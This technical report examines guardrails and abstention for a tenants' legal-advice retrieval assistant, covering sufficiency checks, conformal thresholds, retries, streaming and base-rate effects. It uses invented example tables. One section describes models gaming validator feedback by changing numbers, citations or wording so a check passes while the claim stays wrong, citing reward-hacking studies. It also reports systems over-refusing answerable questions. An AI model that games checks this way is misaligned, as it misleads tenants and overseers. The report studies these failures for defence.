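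An application can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which can understate the model's confidence in the meaning. For example, if a model gives "within 21 days" a probability of 50% and "within three weeks" 45%, the deadline they both state has a probability of 95%. Token probabilities can also be too high. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which makes a model appear more certain.

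The application can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree in meaning. The three different birthdays that Kalai got from one model would have shown that it was guessing. But agreement doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake. When Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though there is only one. If the deposits page is out of date, every answer will probably repeat the old deadline. Each additional answer also costs as much as the first.

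Asking the model how confident it is takes much less compute. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence was unreliable, or became so on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which a suitable prompt or extra training made stated confidence more accurate. Feedback that teaches models to sound sure can also raise the confidence they state.

*Twin Worlds* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for largely ignoring how the supplied evidence affects the answer. This matters for the tenants' assistant because a model trained on a lot of text about subletting may give the same answer every time, with high token probabilities, even when none of the charity's pages mentions subletting.

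### Judging whether the context is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge whether the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite answer. They define context as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. Unlike a support check, this test doesn't need an answer to examine, only the question and the passages.

Contradictory passages count as insufficient context, so a good judge should reject a question if the search returns one page with a 14-day figure and another with a 21-day figure. If the search returns only the outdated page, the context counts as sufficient, because the definition of sufficient context doesn't require the information to be true.

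Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases when given one worked example, and on 87% without it. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 88%. It processes 1,600 tokens at a time and accepts the context if any one chunk is sufficient, so it can miss an answer that combines facts from two chunks.

Joren and colleagues then used the judge to analyse how models answer. In one set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% had insufficient context. Models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, even when the context was sufficient. Retrieval also made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 19%, and for GPT-4o from 34% to 31%. Some of the decrease is welcome, since the passages answered some of the questions, but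 the models also became more likely to give wrong answers when the passages didn't help.

The simplest gate would block every question with insufficient context. It would also block many right answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of those questions. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes the judge had made a mistake. Losing these answers would be a serious drawback for a general assistant. The charity may not mind, because it wants answers that its pages support rather than correct guesses about subletting.

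To keep more of the right answers, the researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the sufficiency verdict and the model's confidence in its answer into one score. To measure confidence, they asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct.

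On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, using the combined score instead of confidence alone raised the share of Gemini's answers that were right by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 27B gained over 10% at the strictest thresholds. On another set, where Gemma got only 18% of questions right, adding the sufficiency verdict did not improve the results. All these models are from 2024, and newer ones may gain less.

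The researchers also tried training models to abstain by replacing some answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Before or after the answer

A gate that runs before generation has only the question and the retrieved passages, so it can use search scores and the sufficiency verdict. Blocking a question at this stage saves money because the main model never processes it, and it prevents the model from inventing an answer that a later check might miss.

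A gate after generation can also use token probabilities, agreement, stated confidence and the support check. It could block the answer "within 30 days", where the context was sufficient but the model got the number wrong. But the application pays for each answer even if the gate blocks it, and it can't show the tenant the answer until the model has finished.

The results in *Sufficient Context* are a good argument for using gates both before and after generation. Models make some errors even when the context is sufficient, and a gate before generation can't catch these. Relying only on a gate after generation would mean having to detect confidently stated fabrications, which is often harder than detecting that no page covers the subject.

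Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it shouldn't answer. *EARS* (2026) mentions LatentRefusal, a method for systems that turn questions into database queries. LatentRefusal uses the model's internal representations to detect requests that the database can't answer. This approach could also help with reasoning models, which may show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. However, it requires access to the model's internal state, which developers usually don't have if they can only use the model through a commercial API.

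### Conformal risk control

The basic rule needs calibrated scores. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, can set a threshold for any score. The charity would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 500 typical questions, run the assistant on them, and have staff mark each answer right or wrong. This is the calibration set.
2. Choose a limit for the error rate, say 5%.
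3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that would still reach a tenant. Call this number W. An abstention doesn't count as an error.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (W + 1) / (500 + 1) is no more than 0.05.

Multiplying both sides by 501 gives W + 1 ≤ 25.05, so the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers. The lowest threshold in the invented table that meets this limit is 0.8.

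The extra 1 allows for the next tenant's question, which the method counts as an error to be safe. The proof treats the 500 calibration questions and the new one as being in random order. The new question is then equally likely to be any of the 501, so if at most 5% of the 501 have wrong answers that pass, the chance that the new question is one of them is also at most 5%. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never causes an error. This holds here because a higher threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but not the reverse.

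The method can't make a bad score useful. If the scores were random, 15% of the answers would be wrong at any threshold. The guarantee would still hold, but the assistant could answer only about 160 of the 500 questions (32%) before it exceeded 24 errors, compared with 375 (75%) in the table.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant gave 24 wrong answers to 500 questions, or 4.8%, which is within the limit. But it answered only 375 of those questions, so 6.4% of its answers were wrong. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of its answers wrong also stays within the limit. A tenant who gets an answer cares about the error rate among answers, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

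Applying the method directly to that rate doesn't work, because the rate can rise when the threshold does. If one of ten answers is wrong and a slightly higher threshold removes a correct one, the error rate goes from 10% to 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for measures that can rise this way, the method may miss its limit by almost any amount.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives each wrong answer a loss of 1 − α, each right answer a loss of −α and each abstention a loss of 0, where α is the maximum allowed error rate. If the average loss is no more than 0, the error rate among answers is no more than α. Removing a right answer still raises the loss, so the standard guarantee doesn't apply. The paper smooths out the rises in the average loss, which gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit, as the calibration set becomes very large.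 The charity could simply choose the stricter threshold of 0.9, at which 4% of the answers in the table were wrong, and check that figure on new questions.

### When the guarantee holds

The limit applies to the error averaged over possible calibration sets as well as possible questions, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. One set of 500 questions may happen to be easy and produce a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of diseased pixels the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, that share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many runs.

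The average can also hide large differences between groups of questions. An assistant that makes errors on 2% of ordinary deposit questions and 30% of lodgers' questions can stay within a 5% overall limit if few lodgers use it.

Future questions must also resemble the calibration set. If the charity collects its 500 questions in spring and thousands of students ask about shared houses in September, the limit may no longer hold. It may also fail if the charity rewrites the prompt, changes its search, or switches models. A provider can also change the model behind a fixed name, as apparently happened with Opus 4.7 in the HALLMARK tests of reference checkers. The charity should therefore mark a new sample regularly and recalculate the threshold.

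### Partial answers and clarifying questions

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a system turns many people away. At 0.9, the assistant in the table declines 200 questions, 137 of which it would have answered correctly. Tenants who get no answer have to phone the charity or look elsewhere, perhaps to a general chatbot that doesn't consult the charity's pages.

A less specific answer can sometimes pass the threshold when a precise one can't. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know". A model that can't name the day of Kalai's birthday might still be 90% sure that it is in autumn. Similarly, the tenants' assistant could confirm that a landlord must list deductions in writing, and add that it couldn't confirm the deadline. AbstentionBench counts both such partial answers and responses that point out what is missing as abstentions.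 Wilcox and colleagues' models could only choose an answer or decline completely, so that test can't show whether the models would have given a useful partial answer.

When the user has the missing information, a question may be better than either an answer or a refusal. The dog owner knows the dog's weight. A tenant knows whether they are a lodger, which matters if the deposit rules differ. Suppose c is 9 and the assistant has an 80% chance of being right without knowing. Answering has an expected score of −1, and abstaining scores 0. If asking costs the tenant 0.1 points in time and raises the chance to 97%, the expected score is

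0.97 − 0.03 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.6

Researchers have begun to train models to do this. *EARS* describes Abstain-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model both for abstaining from unclear requests and for following up with a clarification. An application's output format also has to allow for the question. The charity could add "needs_clarification" to the permitted values of `status`, along with a field for the question.

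Asking the tenant to clarify the subletting question can't help, because the charity's pages lack information they should contain.

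## What happens when a check fails?

When an output fails a check, the application can ask the model for another, correct the text itself, show the user the source passages, decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or only record the failure. Retrying recovers many good answers. But each retry is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check, so retries are riskiest on questions the sources can't answer.

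### The available actions

In a guardrail framework, a library that runs checks around a model, developers usually choose which action to take when each check fails. Guardrails AI, the company behind Rajpal's package, shows how each action handles the same output in its documentation, *Validator OnFail Actions*. In the example, a model returns "damn you!", and a validator that bans the word "damn" rejects it.

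| Action | What the application does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Reask | Sends the model the validator's error message and requests a new output | A new output |
| Fix | Corrects the text in code | "you!" |
| Filter | Drops the field that failed and keeps the others | An empty response |
| Refrain | Returns nothing | An empty response |
| Exception | Stops with an error for the developer's code to handle | An error |
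| No-op | Returns the output and logs the failure | "damn you!" |

A seventh action fixes the text, checks it again, and asks the model for a new output only if the fixed text fails too.

Automatic fixes can make an output pass without making it useful, as "you!" shows. One of Guardrails AI's validators deletes sentences it flags as hallucinated. If it deleted an incorrect deadline from a three-sentence answer about deposits, the tenant would get advice about receipts but no deadline. Deleting an exception for lodgers could make the rest of an answer misleading. Fixing numbers automatically is worse, because it can
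 introduce a new error. If the charity's range check lowered a value of 2100 days to the maximum, 365, the output would pass with an invented number.

NeMo Guardrails separates a check's decision from how that decision is presented. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a check (a "rail" in NVIDIA's terms) returns one of three decisions: allow, block or transform. Checks could previously return true or false, but "true" meant safe in some checks and unsafe in others, so NVIDIA replaced these values with named decisions. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* explains that when a check from NVIDIA's catalogue blocks something, it returns a preset message unless the developer asks for an exception that names the check.

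The charity should ask for the exception, because one preset apology wouldn't suit every failure. A tenant who asks about subletting needs to hear that the pages don't cover it, while a tenant whose answer had a missing brace only needs to try again. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* also recommends exceptions for complicated applications, because the developer's code can handle each failure differently.

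One fallback is to show the retrieved passages without any generated text. Vekariya (2026), in *Stop Trusting Your RAG Pipeline*, describes a payroll and tax assistant that does this when two drafts in a row have faulty citations. He writes that users get less polish but no risk of hallucination. The passages can still be wrong, though. He added guardrails after an incident in which a real tax table was out of date and nobody noticed for three days.

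Passing the question to a person is the most reliable option if someone is available. The charity could send an adviser the question, the draft and the name of the failed check, so the adviser doesn't start from nothing. This only works while failures are few, and a check with many false rejections would soon fill the adviser's queue with good answers.

Logging without blocking is useful when a check is new. In OpenAI's framework, a failed check blocks the output by default, but OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that only reports the result. The charity could run a new support check this way for two weeks, read everything it flags, and count the false rejections before the check affects any tenant.

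Whatever the application does when a check fails, it should keep rejected text out of the conversation history. The sample code in OpenAI's *Quickstart* adds a question and its answer to the history only after both have passed their checks. Otherwise, a rejected answer of "30 days" would be in the prompt for the tenant's next question, and the model could repeat it.

### Intermediate actions and combined scores

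Vekariya's system also has a middle option, an answer with a disclaimer. It computes

score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.25 × citations + 0.25 × consistency + 0.20 × freshness

Relevance is the average similarity between the question and the passages. The other three terms in the score start at 1 and fall as the system finds problems. If the score is 0.85 or more, the user gets the answer. If it is between 0.60 and 0.85, the user gets the answer with a disclaimer, and if it is below 0.60, the user gets only the retrieved documents.

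The published weights have the same flaw as averaging the support scores of claims. Each claim that contradicts its source lowers the consistency term by 0.3. An answer with one contradiction, a relevance of 0.8 and no other faults scores

0.24 + 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.865

The user would get this answer with no disclaimer, even though the system had detected the contradiction. For the tenants' assistant, a contradicted deadline should block the answer regardless of the other scores.

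### The order of the checks

It makes sense to run cheap, deterministic checks first. The tenants' assistant could use this order:

1. Before the model writes anything, discard passages that are too far from the question and flag those that are out of date. If none are left, decline.
2. Parse the output and compare it with the schema.
3. Look up the cited page in the list of retrieved pages.
4. Apply the cross-field rules.
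5. Run the support check on each claim.

The support check runs after steps 2 to 4 because it needs their results. It can't compare a claim with a page until a program has read the page's name and found the page. The earlier steps also report specific failures, which are easier to act on. "The page 'Deposit Disputes Handbook' is not in the list" gives the model more useful information than a low support score. Avoiding unnecessary support checks is a smaller reason for the order. Steps 2 to 4 take almost no time, but if 3% of outputs fail them, the charity avoids only 3% of its support checks.

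Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the total wait is the time of the slowest check instead of the sum of all their times. In NeMo Guardrails, the first check to block ends the process. A check that rewrites text has to run in sequence, because otherwise other checks might read the old version. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. The faster one, IORails, stops running checks in parallel if any of them rewrites text. It also can't run the built-in checks that read retrieved passages, so a support check of that kind needs the slower engine, LLMRails.

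Checks on the user's question can run while the model is already writing. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* gives the example of an application in which 2% of requests are unsafe. The other 98% no longer wait for the input check before generation starts, but the application generates some text for the unsafe 2% that it then throws away. Citation and support checks can't overlap with generation in this way, because they need the model's text.

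### How much delay the checks add

Published delays for guardrails range from hundredths of a second to minutes. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the average response took 0.91 seconds with no guardrails and 1.44 seconds with moderation, jailbreak detection and topic control all running. None of these checks compares an answer with a source.

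NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* gives older timings for support checks, from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* gives timings for a support check that searches a document store, then has an LLM judge compare the text with the search results.

| Check | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model, already in memory | 0.02–0.05 s per claim | NVIDIA |
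| LLM asked for a yes or no | 0.2–0.7 s per claim | NVIDIA |
| Entailment model | 0.3–0.5 s per response | Vekariya |
| Document search and LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | 7.1 s median | OpenAI |
| The same with GPT-5 | 34 s median | OpenAI |

The slowest responses are a bigger problem than the median. With GPT-4.1 mini, the default in OpenAI's table, one check in twenty took more than 43 seconds. With GPT-5, one in twenty took nearly nine minutes or more. GPT-5 was also less accurate. Given one faulty statement and one sound one, it would rate the faulty one as more suspect 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4.1 mini and 93% for GPT-5 mini. These models are now old, and today's would give different figures, but a developer should still measure speed and accuracy separately. OpenAI also found that leaving out the judge's explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average.

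Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* lists a delay of 4.27 ms for the company's own LLM-based checker and 0.53 ms for Microsoft's groundedness check. The figures are probably in seconds, because a request to a remote model can't finish in half a millisecond.

A retry roughly doubles the wait. If the model takes four seconds and the support check takes seven, a tenant waits 22 seconds instead of 11 when the first draft fails.

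### Buffering and streaming

An application that streams its answers must either hold text back until it passes a check (buffering) or show text that it may have to withdraw.

NeMo Guardrails checks streamed output in chunks of 200 tokens. Each later check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, to help it handle sentences that cross the boundary. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows that, by default, the user gets each chunk before the check runs. If the check then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already seen the text. Developers can reverse the order with one setting.

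Published streaming speeds may not apply to checked text. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, over 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The test used the default setting, so 0.55 seconds is the wait for unchecked text. If the text were checked first, the user would also wait for the model to write 200 tokens (about two seconds at the speeds in NVIDIA's other test) and for the check to finish.

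Other products make different choices:

- OpenAI's framework waits for all checks by default. If the developer turns on streaming, the output checks run alongside it, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that bad content may appear briefly.
- Guardrails AI's validators wait for about a sentence of text before they run, according to Guardrails AI's *Streaming*.
- Amazon Bedrock buffers by default, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) explains.
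- Portkey, whose software passes requests between applications and models, sends the full answer first, then checks it and adds the verdict in a final chunk. The application has to decide what to do about an answer that is already on the screen.

Streaming also limits what an application can do about a failure. The only standard actions in Guardrails AI that work with streaming are logging and raising exceptions. NeMo Guardrails doesn't apply rewrites to streamed text, so a developer who turns on streaming to save time may lose the corrections.

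Vekariya holds payroll and tax answers until the entailment check finishes. Where speed matters more, the user gets the answer at once and a correction a few seconds later if the check finds a contradiction. Correcting answers afterwards would be risky for the tenants' assistant, because a tenant could read "30 days" and close the page before the correction arrives. It can't work when the output goes to another program that acts on it immediately, for example by sending an email.

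The charity gains little from streaming anyway. Its answers are far shorter than 200 tokens, so the first chunk would contain the whole answer. A program also can't validate JSON until the closing brace arrives.

### When the check itself breaks

A check can also fail to produce a verdict. The judge's server may be down, or the judge may return text that the program can't read. The application then either lets the output through (failing open) or stops it (failing closed).

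OpenAI's framework fails open by default. If a check can't run, for example because of an invalid model name in the configuration, the framework reports no problem and continues. A single typo could therefore turn off the support check for every answer while the assistant appeared to work normally. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and offers a strict mode that raises an error instead. The framework's hallucination check likewise treats unreadable output from the judge as "not flagged", with a confidence of 0 and an error message in the details.

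By contrast, the IORails engine in the recent version 0.24 of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails stops streamed output when a check fails to run, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The release also stopped the software from treating some unreadable verdicts from content-safety checks as passes, and stopped one of its services from returning a pass when the requested checks couldn't run on the messages it received.

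Optimizely's *Input guardrails FAQ* says that the company's guardrails fail open "by design", because Optimizely would rather let a message through than block a user over a classifier error. This is reasonable for a check on whether questions are on topic, where a missed case does little harm, but it is a poor choice for legal deadlines. If the support check goes down for a day and the assistant fails open, the error rate among answers rises to the model's own rate, possibly without anyone finding out. If the assistant fails closed, every tenant has to phone the charity, and staff will notice within the hour. Showing the retrieved pages would be a good fallback here too, since it needs neither the model nor the check.

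### CiteGuard-RAG

Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, built and tested a system that combines many of these actions. It answers questions about US housing law, so it resembles the tenants' assistant. For each question, the system takes these steps:

1. It retrieves eight passages and gives the model at most four. If the evidence is insufficient, it returns a fixed refusal.
2. The model drafts an answer from the passages and marks the source of each claim.
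3. A validator examines each sentence. The sentence must cite a retrieved passage. It must also either share at least 10% of its words with that passage or have an embedding similarity of at least 0.40 to it.
4. If every sentence passes, the user gets the draft. If not, the model writes one new draft with the validator's findings in its prompt.
5. If the new draft passes, the user gets it. Otherwise the user gets the refusal.

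The researchers chose the two thresholds in pilot runs to avoid rejecting valid paraphrases, which made the validator very lenient. A ten-word sentence needs only one shared word to pass. The false "30 days" claim, with a word-overlap score of 0.875, would pass easily.

The team used 150 of its own housing questions, 200 questions about privacy policies from the PrivacyQA dataset, and 50 from CUAD, a dataset for finding particular clauses in contracts.

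| | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of answers | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.67% | 56% |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 96.4% | 76.47% | 92% |
| First drafts sent back | 0.9% | 30% | 28% |

On the two outside datasets, every citation was valid, but the system also gave many unhelpful refusals. The CUAD percentages imply that it refused 14 of 25 answerable questions and 23 of 25 unanswerable ones. It therefore answered only 13 of the 50 questions, even though the search had found the relevant text every time. Barua and colleagues point out that finding exact clauses differs from ordinary question answering, and CUAD is a hard test for a system built for ordinary questions.

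When the researchers turned the validator off, the share of correct, grounded answers to the housing questions fell from 98.3% to 8.7%, and citation validity fell from 98.3% to 12.3%. They conclude that validation is the main way to control unsupported text. But with the validator on, the system sent back only 0.9% of first drafts, and replacing or refusing so few can't account for a drop of about 90 points. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt or the way the researchers scored answers that no validator had approved.

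The support figures are also partly circular, because an answer counts as supported if it passes the validator's own word-overlap or similarity test, and the system delivers only answers that pass. On PrivacyQA, the share of answers with support (81.33%) and the share of answerable questions refused (18.67%) add up to exactly 100%, so it appears that every answerable question the system didn't refuse counted as supported. Yet accuracy was only 68.5%. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, which compares short answers with long expert-marked passages and so may count a correct answer as wrong. An independent judge or human readers would have measured support better.

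The comparisons of other settings, such as different search methods, probably used fewer questions than the 150 in the main test. Most of the percentages fit a total of about 65. For example, 90.8% appears several times, and it matches 59 out of 65 but no whole number out of 150. With 65 questions, one question changes a result by about 1.5 points.

### How retries change the error rate

Suppose 10% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, and the support check accepts 20% of wrong drafts and 90% of right ones. Among the drafts that it accepts, the share of wrong ones is

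(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4%

The check reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.4%, but it also rejected 17% of drafts, more than half of which were correct.

If every question is equally hard and each new draft is independent of the last, a second attempt after a failed check raises the share of questions answered from 83% to 97%. The share of wrong answers among those delivered stays at 2.4%, because every accepted draft has been through the same process.

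But questions aren't equally hard. For the subletting question, every draft that gives an answer is wrong. The chance that the check accepts at least one of n independent drafts is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If a check catches 80% of errors, the tenant's chance of getting an invented answer is 20% with one attempt, 36% with two and 48.8% with three.

Now suppose that 10 of every 100 questions are like this and that the model always answers the other 90 correctly. The share of first drafts that are wrong is still 10%. The last column shows the score under the basic rule for abstention, which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 9 for a wrong one.

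| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong, as share of answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 2.4% | 63 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 3.6 | 3.9% | 57 |
| 3 | 89.9 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 46 |

The third attempt adds 0.8 right answers and 1.3 wrong ones. By then the system has answered most of the answerable questions, and seven of every eight remaining questions are unanswerable. At this penalty, even the second attempt does more harm than good.

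*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in real models. The researchers generated 200 solutions for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and simulated an application that keeps trying until a solution passes the tests. With more attempts, a larger share of the accepted solutions were faulty, because the easy tasks passed early and the hard ones remained. When the researchers penalized faulty solutions, the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could become negative.

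In practice, successive drafts aren't independent. If the model keeps generating the same false claim, such as "two weeks' notice", and the check rejects it every time, more attempts won't change the result. A false claim is most likely to pass when each draft contains a new one, because one of them may happen to resemble a sentence on the source page.

The best protection is to keep unanswerable questions out of the retry loop. A gate that checks whether the passages are sufficient can stop many of them before the first draft. The application can also reserve retries for faults for which a correct output exists. A missing field is an ideal case, because a sound schema check never accepts an output without it, however many times the model retries. For low support scores, the charity should allow one retry at most, and only if its own tests show that the retry produces enough additional right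 answers.

### Feedback can teach the model to pass the check

The model usually receives a message explaining why its draft failed, which makes a retry more likely to succeed. But the message describes what the check measures, and the model can pass the check without correcting the claim.

Suppose the page gives 21 days and the model writes "Within 21 days" with a value of 30 in the `days` field. The cross-field rule rejects the output because the two numbers differ. The model can satisfy the rule by changing either the field to 21 or the sentence to "Within 30 days". If a check flags a missing citation, the model can cite the nearest page. If a check flags low word overlap, the model can copy more of the page's wording and keep the same wrong number.

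Reward hacking is improving a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It happens even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote essays and another scored them and suggested improvements, which the first model used to revise its work. Human annotators rated the same essays by the same criteria. Over repeated revisions, the evaluating model's scores diverged from the human ratings.

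Mistaken feedback can also spoil a correct answer. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases as feedback on their code. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests, and training on such cases reduced the problem without removing it. In the tenants' assistant, if the check fails to match "three weeks" with "21 days" and wrongly reports the deadline as unsupported, the model may replace it with a different one.

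The problem can become permanent if developers train a model on the check's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. Whenever the checker accepted a wrong answer, training made similar answers more likely. In one language model, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The charity would run this risk if it fine-tuned its assistant on every answer that passed the support check.

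Feedback is safer when it directs the model to the evidence. "Compare the deadline with this sentence from the deposits page, and return 'insufficient_evidence' if the page gives none" is better than "support score 0.05, minimum 0.7", because it gives the model the fact it needs and lets it abstain if the page has no deadline. CiteGuard-RAG's results don't show whether its feedback worked. On PrivacyQA, the validator accepted about 59 of 60 second drafts, but Barua and colleagues don't report how many were correct. The charity can check its own assistant's feedback by having staff grade accepted first and second drafts separately. If the second drafts are wrong much more often, the assistant should decline to answer after the first failure.

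## How do a guardrail's mistakes combine with the model's?

A check with fixed error rates becomes less useful as the model improves. It has fewer bad answers to catch but wrongly blocks just as many good ones, and eventually it can do more harm than good.

### One check and two models

Suppose the tenants' assistant writes 10,000 answers a year, and 3% of them are ungrounded. The support check catches 90% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. The charity then switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors and keeps the check.

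| | First model (3% bad) | Better model (0.3% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers written | 300 | 30 |
| Bad answers caught | 270 | 27 |
| Bad answers delivered | 30 | 3 |
| Good answers blocked | 485 | 499 |
| Share of blocks that were right | 36% | 5% |
| Share of delivered answers that are bad | 0.32% | 0.03% |

With the first model, the check cuts the share of bad answers from 3% to 0.32%. With the better model, it blocks good answers for 499 tenants and bad answers for 27. If the charity removed the check, 0.3% of the better model's answers would be bad, about the same share as for the first model with the check, and no tenant would lose a good answer.

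The charity could easily miss this. The total number of blocks falls only from 755 to about 526, because most of the original blocks were mistakes. The new model makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, but anyone watching only the number of blocks would conclude that it was slightly better.

For a base rate b, a catch rate d (the share of bad answers the check stops) and a false rejection rate f (the share of good answers it stops), the general formulas are

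precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

share of delivered answers that are bad = b·(1 − d) / (b·(1 − d) + (1 − b)·(1 − f))

Ignoring the base rate b when interpreting an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty references in HALLMARK, but at a 2% base rate its precision is only 4%, because so many references are valid that false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

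A guardrail's published precision, the share of its flags that are right, applies only at the test's base rate of faulty answers. Chen and colleagues' LLM judge had a precision of 60% on TRIVIA+, a benchmark where 35% of the answers are faulty. If the test set had the same share of faulty answers, the judge must have flagged about 29% of the good ones, and at a base rate of 3% only about 8% of its flags would be right.

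The check in the table is also better than most real ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, while the best detectors on LLM-AggreFact reach about 80%. With the first model, a check that caught 80% of bad answers and wrongly blocked 20% of good ones would catch 240 bad answers and block 1,940 good ones.

### When the check is worth having

Let H be the harm done by a bad answer that reaches a tenant, and K the cost of wrongly blocking a good one. Per answer, the check prevents b·d·H of harm on average and causes (1 − b)·f·K. It is worth having if the first amount is larger, that is, if

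H / K > (1 − b)·f / (b·d)

The right-hand side is the number of good answers blocked for each bad one caught. For the first model it is 485/270, so a bad answer must do more than about 1.8 times as much harm as blocking a good one. For the better model it is 498.5/27, or about 18.5. With the less accurate check, the ratios would be about 8 for the first model and 83 for the better one.

The scoring rule used earlier for abstention deducts 9 points for a wrong answer, which makes H/K 9. The check in the table then gains 1,945 points with the first model and loses about 256 with the better one.

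K and H both depend on the application. K may be half an hour of someone's time if a tenant has to phone the charity after every block, but only a few seconds of waiting if the model writes a second draft that passes. H varies from question to question. A wrong answer about a court deadline may lead a tenant to lose the whole deposit, whereas a wrong tip about receipts does little damage. The charity could therefore keep the check for deadlines and drop it for general advice.

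The formula leaves out the cost of running the check, which should be added to the harm the check causes. It also assumes that catching a bad answer prevents all of its harm, which isn't true if a retry produces another invented answer that passes the check.

### Resetting the threshold

The charity can keep the check as it is, remove it, or change its threshold. The table gives invented error rates for one check at four thresholds, with H/K still at 9. The last two columns show the net benefit per 10,000 answers, measured in wrongful blocks.

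| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Good answers blocked | Net benefit, first model | Net benefit, better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 15% | 1,164 | −1,234 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 5% | 1,945 | −256 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.5% | 1,880 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.3% | 1,321 | 105 |

The best threshold is 0.7 for the first model and 0.3 for the better one. With the first model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 blocks about 7.5 more good answers for each additional bad one caught, which is worthwhile when H/K is 9. With the better model, the same step blocks about 78, which is too many.

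So a charity that upgrades its model and leaves the threshold alone may turn a useful check into a harmful one. If it switches to a cheaper model that makes more errors, it should probably raise the threshold. The base rate can also change without a new model, such as when the charity rewrites its pages or tenants start asking about a new law.

The base rate also affects the choice of detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, a single detector had a precision of 57% and an ensemble had 13%, because the ensemble raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. The paper recommends that practitioners derive thresholds from their own base rate.

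### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

The calculations above assume that the check catches 90% of either model's errors. In practice, a better model's errors may be harder to detect.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. When measuring how often the judges rejected wrong solutions, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, to keep the comparison fair. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges.

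Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Using a stronger judge didn't solve this, since GPT-4o improved the results on strong models' solutions barely more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

If the charity's catch rate fell by the same factor, from 90% to 22.5%, the check would catch about 7 of the better model's 30 bad answers, and the break-even ratio would rise from 18.5 to about 74. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because the judges in the experiment had no reference answer, while a support check can compare "30 days" with the deposits page.

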